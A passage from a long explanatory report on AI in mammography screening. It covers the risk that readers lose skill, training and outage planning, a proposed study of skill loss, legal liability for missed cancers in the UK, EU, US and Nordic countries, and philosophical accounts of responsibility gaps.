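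Most rejections are correct, so a meeting that shows readers only the mistaken ones could easily lead them to accept flags they should reject. A fair review would also include rejected flags that proved harmless, without telling readers beforehand which were which.

Radiologists can get some feedback sooner by reviewing cases with colleagues and by doing the follow-up tests on their own findings. The researcher Miglioretti argues in AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* that they learn from both. The English guidance requires readers to work in recall clinics as well as read, and a programme that adopts AI should be cautious about dropping that rule. Pesapane recommends that readers write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or its result overrides theirs. After a year, these notes would show where the software fails in their own department.

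Capio S:t Göran in Stockholm was the first hospital to replace the second reader with AI in population-wide screening, and its staff listed the risks beforehand. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise and recommends tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. A rise in agreement would be hard to interpret, because it could mean blind trust or better software. Agreement on cases where the AI later proved wrong would be more informative, but such cases are rare. The study did not test any of its proposed measures.

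### Training new readers

Staff in Stockholm raised loss of skill among future radiologists as one risk. Their remedy was to have juniors make shadow assessments, which count for training but don't affect the woman's result. The NHS could start this quickly because its screening software already lets trainees enter an opinion on a case that has a final result, and ignores that opinion when it works out whether the case needs arbitration.

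Shadow reading would also let trainees see the plainly normal mammograms that other readers no longer see when AI clears them alone. They could read each one unaided, then compare their decision with the AI's marks and the known outcome. New consultants in England who want to arbitrate must have read at least 5,000 cases as trainees. At two minutes each, that would take about 170 hours, or about a month of full-time work, plus supervisors' time.

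American rules leave more room for radiologists never to learn to read without AI. A new radiologist must read 240 mammograms under direct supervision within six months, but the personnel rules do not prohibit showing the AI's marks on all of them. They also require eight hours of training before a radiologist reads images from a new type of mammography, but require no such training for AI.

A programme could require new readers to pass an unaided test before they get access to the software. One PERFORMS set would be an unreliable basis for that decision. With about 35 cancers in a set, a trainee's measured sensitivity could easily be eight points too high or too low, and the gap between newcomers and experienced readers is only 13 points. Using three sets would reduce the typical error to between four and five points.

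So far, only expert opinion supports having staff learn to read images without AI before they use it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review on ultrasound, recommends this order so that staff can work safely when the tool is unavailable or wrong, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of skill loss in that field.

### Rehearsing for an outage

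The Stockholm staff also worried that the AI might shut down or reach the end of its technical life. A short outage should be manageable. A centre that screens 400 women a week does about 800 readings under double reading and 450 under triage like MASAI's. A week without AI would therefore add about 350 readings, which would take about two and a half hours at the Norwegian median of 25 seconds each, not counting any extra arbitration. Women in England should get their results within two weeks of screening, so a centre there could also wait a few days for the software to be restored.

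If the AI failed for months, screening services would need more readers. In England, directors of screening may use retired readers who have worked in screening for at least the past five years, have good results and keep up with audits. The NHS Breast Screening Programme also lets one service read for another, but only if the helping service has spare capacity and all its own readers still meet the minimum volume. If neighbouring centres use the same product, a fault could affect them all at once, leaving none with spare capacity to help the others. Buying different products within a region would reduce that risk, but services would have to set and check a separate threshold for each product.

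Rehearsals would show whether the plan works. A centre could switch the AI off for a day every few months, without much warning, and compare its recall rate and reading times with those from before it had AI. The result would matter most under AI-only clearance, where readers are no longer used to an ordinary mix of mammograms. A day's recalls are too few to judge one reader, but a centre-wide rate of 10% instead of 5% would be obvious. The day can also count as one of the protected sessions.

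### A study that could detect skill loss

After reviewing the evidence across medicine, Sánchez concludes that researchers should measure clinicians' performance both with and without AI. For mammography, the study could be fairly simple. Researchers would recruit readers at centres about to introduce AI and a comparison group at centres that will continue without it. Both groups would read a test set without AI before the change and a new one every year afterwards. Some sets would be harder than others, but a harder set would lower both groups' scores, so the researchers would compare how much each group's scores changed. The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group.

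If each reader saw 70 cancers a year in the tests, a study with about 40 readers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall in sensitivity of five percentage points. With 20 cancers per reader, it would need about 95 readers per group. Both figures assume a starting sensitivity of 85% and true changes that vary between readers by about five points. Readers at the same centre tend to perform similarly, so the study would need somewhat more readers than this, but England alone has more than 750.

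The tests should include plenty of cancers that AI tends to miss, since readers need their unaided skill most for those. Readers should also rate how suspicious each case looks, because otherwise a group that had only become less willing to recall women would seem to have lost skill. Retesting the AI group after a few weeks of reading without it would help show whether a drop in performance was a habit or a lasting loss of skill.

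The UK could do much of this with records it already collects, because readers inside and outside the EDITH trial take the same PERFORMS test sets. The comparison group would have to come from centres outside the trial, because every trial centre uses AI on some days. If the NHS later adopts AI everywhere, no comparison group will remain, so researchers need to obtain the baseline scores now.

EDITH could also help with the main weakness of test sets: readers may take more care when they know they are being tested. Its AI-free arm should include about 220,000 women and, at eight detectable cancers per 1,000 women, about 1,760 such cancers. That is almost enough to detect a fall in first readers' sensitivity during ordinary clinic work from 85% in the first half of the trial to 80% in the second.

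## Who is legally liable when a cancer is missed

A woman who learns that her last mammogram already showed her cancer can seek compensation from the hospital or clinic, the reader, or the company that made the AI. In December 2026, the hospital and the reader are much easier to sue than the company. She normally has to prove that they were negligent, meaning that their careless work caused harm. A claim against the company depends largely on product liability law, which is changing in the EU this month and may change in the UK after 2027. The Nordic countries have compensation schemes that do not require patients to prove anyone was careless.

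### What a patient has to prove

Lawyers break a negligence claim into duty, standard of care, breach, causation and harm. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, only one of two readers noticed a 65-year-old woman's fast-growing cancer, and the AI scored her mammogram 2 out of 10. Suppose her programme had replaced the reader who noticed the cancer with AI, and she had received a letter saying her mammogram was normal.

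A clinician who reads a patient's images clearly owes her reasonable care, but it is harder to define what counts as reasonable. Under the Bolam test, which English courts have used since 1957, doctors are not negligent if they acted in a way that a responsible body of doctors in the same field accepts, even if that body is small. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Anderson, Torreggiani and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 case that a surgeon won although 989 of 1,000 surgeons would have operated differently. A judge can still reject the accepted practice if it does not stand up to logical analysis. In Ireland, under a 1989 judgment, the patient must show that the doctor failed in a way that no doctor of equal status would have if acting with ordinary care. American states generally compare the radiologist with a reasonably careful colleague, and a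 jury usually decides, rather than a judge as in England.

To prove breach, the 65-year-old's lawyers would point out that one trained reader saw the cancer. The defence would reply that another trained reader, working carefully, did not, and neither did the software.

She would also have to prove causation, meaning that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had negligently failed to refer a man with a cancerous lump, and the delay cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived long-term even with prompt treatment. Many American states, however, allow some compensation for a lost chance.

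Texas Medical Liability Trust's *Failure to properly interpret a screening mammogram* describes an American claim in which causation was the main difficulty. The plaintiffs' experts said the mass was visible on a mammogram taken seven months before the diagnosis. Reviewers for the defence, and one for the plaintiffs, said the patient would have needed the same surgery, chemotherapy, radiation and hormone therapy even with an earlier diagnosis. The experts also disagreed about whether the cancer had advanced in those seven months. The case was settled on the radiologist's behalf without a court ruling on these disputes.

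A slow-growing cancer can make causation harder to prove. The 69-year-old in the German study had one. If readers had dismissed her AI score of 10, a two-year delay might have barely changed her treatment. The 65-year-old had a type of cancer that tends to grow fast, so a delay would be more likely to matter, unless the cancer was already too advanced for earlier treatment to help.

### Why a missed cancer is not by itself negligence

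Competent readers regularly miss cancers that a second reader catches. If every such miss counted as negligence, nearly every screening radiologist would be negligent several times a year.

People judge a missed cancer after they know about it, so their judgment is prone to hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the American radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who didn't. A fairer method is to mix the old mammogram with ordinary ones and give them to readers who don't know the outcome. If half of these readers also miss the cancer, it is hard to call the original reader careless.

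A hospital can be at fault even when the reader is not, for example if it set an unsuitable AI threshold, gave readers too little time or failed to train them. A patient can then claim that the hospital itself was negligent, though she would need records of how it chose, tested and monitored the software.

### What an AI flag adds to the evidence

The original record of a missed cancer usually contains only an image and a normal report, but if AI was used, it may also contain a dated mark on the exact spot where the cancer later appeared. The article *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently in their image archives. Lawyers then ask why the reader rejected a warning about the cancer, rather than whether the reader should have seen it.

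Anderson and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who dismisses a mark should say so in the report. If the lesion turns out to be cancer, the radiologist can then argue that they had an honest difference of opinion with the software. But Anderson and colleagues worry that commenting on every false alarm would massively increase the workload. The London data suggest a smaller burden for screening. Arbitrators there overruled the AI for about 526 women per 10,000 screened. If all of England used that software, that rate would mean roughly 113,000 notes a year. At 30 seconds per note, writing them would take about 940 hours, or some 3% of the time spent on double reading at 25 seconds per reading. The one-line notes that Pesapane recommends for feedback would also serve this purpose.

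A rejected AI flag is weaker evidence of fault than it looks. Only about one in 26 of the women whose flags the London arbitrators overruled had cancer, but a court hears only about the one woman whose case is before it. In many of the cancer cases, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so the saved mark could even help the defence.

Lawyers may also be able to create a flag years later by running AI on an old mammogram. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a study in which researchers ran Genius AI Detection on past mammograms. In one case, a 54-year-old woman found a lump 11 months after a negative result, and the software marked the right place on her original mammogram. Even a clinic that has never used AI could face such evidence. To weigh it fairly, a court would need to know how many harmless spots the same software would have marked on other women's mammograms that day, which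 the image alone does not show.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI changes people's judgement of a radiologist. In their 2025 experiment in the journal NEJM AI, 1,334 US adults acted as jurors in written malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI found and whether they learned its error rate. The table combines figures for the brain bleed from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

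| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but jurors' support for the radiologist was nearly 20 percentage points lower when the AI found it than when there was no AI. When the AI missed it too, support was only slightly higher than with no AI. In the fifth version, the AI found the bleed and jurors learned how often its positive results are wrong. Bernstein says people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it makes errors.

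It is less obvious why telling jurors the AI's error rate should help a radiologist when the AI agreed with them. Perhaps jurors who learn that the software rarely misses a bleed conclude that this one was hard to see.

The team's second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, used only the brain bleed case. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result visible. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. The 95% confidence interval for the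 difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

With two readings, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI. Jurors probably saw an independent first reading as a sign of care, although it didn't help the patient, since the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion twice. AuntMinnie describes the result as jurors penalising doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding, but that cannot be right, because the radiologist had overruled the AI in both versions.

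If the result carried over to screening, some reading designs would expose readers to more blame than others. Triage as in MASAI and EDITH resembles the single-reading version, because readers know the AI's result from the start. With AI as the second reader, or with an alert like Vara's safety net, the reader judges the mammogram first. Any legal advantage of these designs would not show that reading first makes people more accurate, and the evidence for that was weak.

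Neither experiment involved mammography or a real jury. Participants read a short account, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. In the second experiment they decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, not whether earlier treatment would have helped, which is often the hardest part of a breast cancer claim. A patient with stroke symptoms is also far more likely to have something wrong than a woman without symptoms at a routine screen. The second experiment did not test whether two readings reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality, as AJMC (2026) notes.

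Courts that want to hear error rates will also have to decide which ones. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calculates what would happen if AI cleared mammograms without a human reader. Among 85,220 cleared examinations, 223 were of women with cancer, or 0.26%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, so the researchers preferred to count only the other 141, which gives 0.17%. The rate falls to 0.11% if AI helps radiologists find 70% of the 66 cancers they had missed among the mammograms it did not clear. In a case about a cancer the AI cleared, the plaintiff's lawyer could use these data to cite a rate of one in 380, and the defence could use them to cite one in 900.

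### Could fear of blame raise recalls?

Readers are more likely to be sued for dismissing a cancer than for unnecessarily recalling a healthy woman, who may be anxious for weeks but will rarely sue. An AI flag in the record makes the legal risk of dismissing a cancer more visible, and the safest response for the reader is to recall the woman. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

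If fear of liability had led the London arbitrators to accept just a tenth of the flags they overruled, they would have recalled 240 more women, about nine of whom would have had cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to 4.4%. If they had accepted half of the flags, it would have risen to 6.5%.

In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% of respondents from the American Society of Breast Imaging named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. This fear may be exaggerated. In 2013 the radiologist Michael Linver told a breast imaging meeting that the risk of being sued was much lower than most radiologists estimated, according to Yee in *ARRS BIS*.

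Radiologists may disagree with AI less over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Fear of blame could explain part of this decline, but so could growing trust in the software or a lack of time, since each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled.

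Evidence from breast screening suggests the opposite. The London arbitrators were reading old mammograms, so no patient could sue them over a decision, which may have made them less cautious than readers in a live service. But in Aberdeen, where the women were awaiting results, arbitrators still dismissed nearly all the cases that only the AI had flagged. British readers may feel less exposed than American ones because they arbitrate together and the NHS normally pays the damages. The effect of fear of being sued on recalls is therefore most worth measuring in the United States, where a single radiologist makes the decision and is often the person sued.

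### The UK: the NHS trust usually pays

A patient in England would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the screening service. The trust is liable for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability). It also has a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible for careful treatment even when it gives part of the work to someone else.

The fullest account of how this applies to AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The statement does not bind courts, but they have cited the taskforce's earlier ones. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue the AI or hold a trust vicariously liable for the AI's mistake. But Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, writes in *Who is liable if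 AI goes wrong?* that a trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a developer for a defective tool.

A woman whose cancer the AI scored below the threshold could still lose her case if the reader, the trust and the developer all behaved reasonably. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relies on AI that turns out to be wrong. The defence will argue that nobody breached a duty, and the claim will fail. A non-delegable duty does not solve the problem, because it is a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken, so the patient still has to show that someone was careless.

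AI-only clearance would make this the usual situation, since there would be no reader whose work a court could examine. The patient's lawyers would have to find fault with the trust's choice of product, its threshold or its monitoring. A trust that used Transpara this way would be in a weak position, because the maker says the product's European certificate does not cover autonomous use.

A reader could also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. For now, such a claim against an NHS screening reader would probably fail. Two human readers remain the national standard outside trials, so a reader who works without AI is doing what nearly all colleagues do. That defence will weaken if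 EDITH succeeds and the NHS adopts AI.

The Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which NHS Resolution runs, pays damages in NHS cases, so a reader employed by a trust does not normally pay a patient personally. Trusts pay into the scheme according to their size, specialties and past claims, as explained in NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts frequently asked questions*. In September 2026 NHS Resolution published guidance confirming that its schemes cover negligence claims when clinicians use AI, on the usual terms. The guidance warns that trusts may take on extra liability if they agree to carry a supplier's product risk. A trust that has paid a patient can try to recover money from the developer under their contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, so the purchase contract may decide who finally pays.

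A patient may struggle to sue the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The Act was written for physical goods, so it probably does not cover software on its own, though it might cover an X-ray machine with AI built into it. The same algorithm could then count as a product in one hospital and not in another, depending on how it was delivered. The patient can still sue the developer for negligence, and Whittaker thinks that makers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable if they were careless. Mammography AI is such an application, but the patient would have to prove the carelessness, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

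The Law Commission is reviewing this law for the government in its *Product liability* project, and provisionally proposes to treat software and AI as products however they are supplied. Under the proposals, courts could also presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, unless the producer disproved it. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate, so British patients are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

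Device regulation may change too. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis already counts as a medical device in the UK. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended a new framework. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that it would include staged authorisation, more regular reporting on how AI performs in use, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Contracts would also set out what the maker and the healthcare provider must each do to control risks. The government has not yet responded. The Commission's members had agreed early on that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI. The Commission asked health departments to ensure that patients have access to redress, but a critic quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged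 authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations on product liability.

### The EU: new rules for makers, later rules for hospitals

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles the question that remains open in Britain. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, regardless of fault (Covington, 2025). Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the second date after publishing the Directive.

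Many EU countries will probably miss the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, including Sweden and Denmark. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others, including France, had taken first steps. Spain, where the AITIC trial took place, was one of five with no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot use the Directive against a private company and has to rely on the old national law until parliament passes the new one.

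Under the new rules, a patient must still show that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A missed cancer is not enough to show a defect, because software that works as designed still misses some cancers at any threshold. She would have a better case if an update had lowered the scores of suspicious images, or if the maker had failed to warn that the software flags far fewer mammograms from one make of X-ray machine. Blum and colleagues found such a gap in Switzerland. The maker might reply that the programme chose the threshold and should have tested it on its own machines.

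The Directive makes such a case easier to bring. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or its effect, the court can presume either one unless the company rebuts it. The maker of a defective product owes the patient the same amount even if someone else also made a mistake, such as a reader who overlooked the cancer. This rule matters in screening because there is usually a human reader whom the maker would otherwise blame.

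In most countries, makers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland does not allow this defence, and Germany allows it for most products. Software on the market before 9 December remains under the old rules, so those rules will also apply to many of the first claims about AI now in use. Because interval cancers can take two or three years to appear, courts may not see a mammography case under the new rules until about 2030.

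Hospitals and readers remain subject to each country's own negligence law. The EU's AI Act will add duties for them from 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Act treats AI in medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk, and the duties for these systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. The duties for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

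From August 2028, makers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital or screening programme, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not expressly require a person to check each result from a medical device, so it is debatable whether a monthly audit would be enough oversight when AI alone clears mammograms. A programme that ignored the maker's instructions would break the Act either way.

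Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for screening, because a programme that kept only the minimum could delete the record of what the AI did with a woman's mammogram before she discovers an interval cancer. A sensible period is at least one screening round plus the time national law allows for a claim.

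The Act does not itself give an injured patient a right to damages, but a breach could help her claim. Failure to meet mandatory safety requirements counts towards showing a defect under the Product Liability Directive, and a hospital that ignored its duties would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The duties may also change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that medical devices are likely to remain under both the AI Act and device law. However, the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

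### The United States: the radiologist signs the report

In American law, any claim over a missed cancer centres on the radiologist. Federal mammography quality rules require the physicians who interpret mammograms to be licensed and specially trained, and every report must name the physician who interpreted the images. These rules do not appear to let AI clear a mammogram on its own. A radiologist may use AI, but the named physician remains responsible for the interpretation, and in a clinic where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, no second reader or arbitration panel shares the blame.

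Most mammography AI, including Transpara, reached the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this clearance does not generally block injury claims against the maker under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled that the FDA's stricter premarket approval does block most such claims.

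A claim against the software's maker is possible but difficult. State courts differ on whether software counts as a product. In many states, a maker of medical products also meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, so clear instructions about the software's limits may be enough. If those instructions state that the radiologist must make the final decision, the maker can argue that the radiologist's judgement, not the software, caused the harm. Anderson and colleagues observed in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare software liable, and had left responsibility with the radiologist. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025) reviewed 38 articles and found that it is unresolved who is liable when a radiologist relies on an FDA-cleared tool that misses an abnormality.

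FDA clearance does not protect the radiologist either. It shows that the product may be sold for a stated purpose, but not that a particular clinic used a suitable threshold or that the radiologist was right to accept its result.

### No-fault compensation in the Nordic countries

Sweden, Norway and Denmark, where much of the research on AI screening took place, compensate most injured patients through national schemes outside the courts. Applying is free, and the scheme's staff and medical advisers investigate the claim, so the patient does not have to identify a careless person or prove a case against a hospital's lawyers. The money comes from public bodies or from insurance that healthcare providers must have. Doctors are disciplined through a separate process, so staff can admit a mistake without being punished for it.

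No-fault schemes compensate only some women whose cancers were missed. In Sweden and Denmark, assessors ask whether an experienced specialist would have made the diagnosis at the time from the same images. Norwegian law requires a failure in the care, even if nobody is to blame for it. The delay must also have harmed the patient. A woman whose cancer was invisible, or so faint that a good specialist could have overlooked it, normally gets nothing. The experienced-specialist standard is more generous to patients than Bolam, because it is not enough for the defence to find a few respectable doctors who would have made the same mistake.

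The schemes also cover injuries from faulty medical equipment. If a software update made an AI system miss obvious cancers, a patient could be compensated without anyone first deciding whether the maker, the hospital or the reader was responsible. An AI that misses a cancer at its normal error rate is a harder case, because the software has not broken down. The assessors might ask what an experienced specialist would have seen. That test makes sense for MASAI's low-scoring mammograms, which one radiologist read. Applying it to AI-only clearance would be odd, because the programme had decided that no specialist would look, but it would protect patients well, because a woman could be compensated for any cancer that a good reader would have found. None of the three countries appears to have settled the point.

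### No court ruling yet

No court appears to have decided a case about AI and a missed cancer on a mammogram, and no pending case seems to be public. Few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. NHS guidance on AI that takes notes during appointments describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted", according to Pulse.

Patients may have complained even though there are no rulings. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, like the one in Texas, and those that go to trial take years. In Indiana, a 42-year-old woman had a screening mammogram in August 2018 and later sued two radiologists for failing to diagnose her breast cancer. *Indiana Jury Awards Woman $50k in Medical Malpractice Lawsuit* (Srivastava, 2025) reported the verdict in January 2025, more than six years after the mammogram. Nothing in the report suggests that AI was involved. At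 that pace, a woman screened when Ambinder's clinic began using Transpara in 2024 might not get a verdict until 2030.

Earlier imaging technologies also took years to reach the courts, but the delay shortened. In Berlin's records from Cook County, Illinois, cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the first lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The delay was eight years for CT and four for MRI. Mammography AI has been in clinical use long enough that a first lawsuit can be expected.

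## How responsibility for a missed cancer could be divided

A lawsuit over a missed cancer mainly settles who pays. The woman may also want to know who was to blame and why nobody recalled her, and she can be compensated without learning either. Different people may be the ones who should pay, take the blame and explain what happened.

### Causing, blame, explanation and payment

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and each raises a different question about a missed cancer. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart listed four in 1968, and later writers have revised his list. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish being blameworthy for a wrong from having to explain one's reasons to other people. *What's my role?* (2024) also distinguishes causing an outcome from being legally liable for it, which can mean paying compensation.

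| Kind of responsibility | Question about a missed cancer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Whose act or output helped delay the diagnosis? | Making a difference to what happened |
| Blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | Knowledge, and enough control to have acted differently |
| Explanation | Who must tell the woman why nobody recalled her? | Having reasons, or access to other people's |
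| Payment | Who compensates her? | Money and legal standing |

A reader who clears a mammogram showing a cancer that hardly anyone could have seen has helped delay the diagnosis but deserves no blame. An NHS trust may have to pay compensation for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did nothing wrong.

Software can delay a diagnosis. If it gives a mammogram a 2 instead of a 10, one person may look at the images instead of two. It can also be responsible for a task, such as the second reading. But it can't deserve blame, because blame requires someone who understood, or should have understood, what was at stake. It can generate an explanation for a low score, but a person has to vouch for that explanation, answer the woman's next question and change something if the answer is bad. It also can't pay compensation, because it owns nothing. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023)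 treats AI systems as unable to bear moral or legal responsibility.

"The system missed it" can only describe a cause of the missed cancer. When the question is who is to blame, who must explain the error or who must pay compensation, "the system" has to mean the company that made the software, the programme that bought it and set its threshold, or the staff who used it.

### When nobody had enough control

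Perhaps none of these people deserves blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn make this increasingly common. With an ordinary machine, we hold the operator responsible if the machine worked as its manual describes and the manufacturer responsible if it didn't. The operator has control because the manual sets out how the machine will behave. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case. Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody could justly be blamed.

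One of Matthias's examples is close to breast screening. Researchers had built software to find lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. They made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias argues that the programmer had done the best anyone could and was not to blame for the false alarms, provided that everyone knew the software's limits. He considers having an expert check each result, but points out that the software was meant for places without an experienced pathologist.

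Breast screening differs from this example in two ways. First, Matthias relies heavily on machines that keep learning while in use, whereas mammography products generally stay the same between updates, so a programme can test the version it will use. Second, a programme that lets AI clear mammograms usually has readers but has decided not to have them read the low-scoring ones, and whoever made that decision can be asked to defend it.

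Matthias grants that people can predict such a machine's behaviour statistically, but says that a statistical prediction doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He is right about any one woman, since the people who set the threshold could not have known that her cancer would fall below it. But screening programmes mostly make decisions about rates. Whoever chooses a threshold knows that some cancers will fall below it, can estimate how many, and can be held responsible for accepting that number.

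Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that such gaps are older than AI. Large organisations have always produced harms to which many people each contributed a little, known in philosophy as the problem of many hands. They warn that if everyone involved has a good excuse, people have less reason to prevent the next harm, and the victims may look for a scapegoat.

### When one person absorbs the blame

The person working most closely with a machine is often made the scapegoat when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology.

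Her main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early news reports mostly blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank and managers had ignored a recurring fault. In aviation, software now controls most of a typical flight, yet the American rule that makes the pilot directly responsible for operating the aircraft has not changed for decades.

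Elish also describes a case where the operator escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could notice the fault only when patients said they were in pain. Investigators had also traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

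A mammogram reader is somewhere between the two. A missed cancer also comes to light late, so there is time to investigate. But the reader had the image, and the cancer is easy to see once somebody points it out. A badly chosen threshold doesn't show on the image. Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly American ones, and she picked her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens.

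Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make the legal version of this argument, with reference to English law, in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from everyone else, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. A patient who sues a clinician needs less evidence than one who has to find a defect in opaque software, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. Even when the employer pays, the claim normally rests on a finding that the clinician was negligent. Clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

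*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters who is liable, even if the patient gets her money either way, because a lawsuit harms clinicians in more than financial ways and companies that never pay for errors have no reason to make their software better than it must be to sell. The paper also argues that professional regulation can remove poor clinicians, while developers face nothing comparable. The claim about developers is too strong for mammography AI, because medical device regulators can restrict a product or have it withdrawn.

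Lawton and colleagues worry most about software that recommends a decision which the clinician can only accept or replace. They are less worried about radiology products that highlight areas of an image and leave the report to the clinician. An AI prompt on a visible spot fits that description, since the reader can look at the spot and judge it. A bare score of 2 does not, because the reader can't see what it is based on. (Lawton, a hospital doctor, declares himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of interests.)

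### Control before the mammogram arrives

If the reader had too little control, perhaps somebody else had enough at an earlier point. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a theory of control that allows for this. They wrote it for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They start from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" and still control very little, like someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

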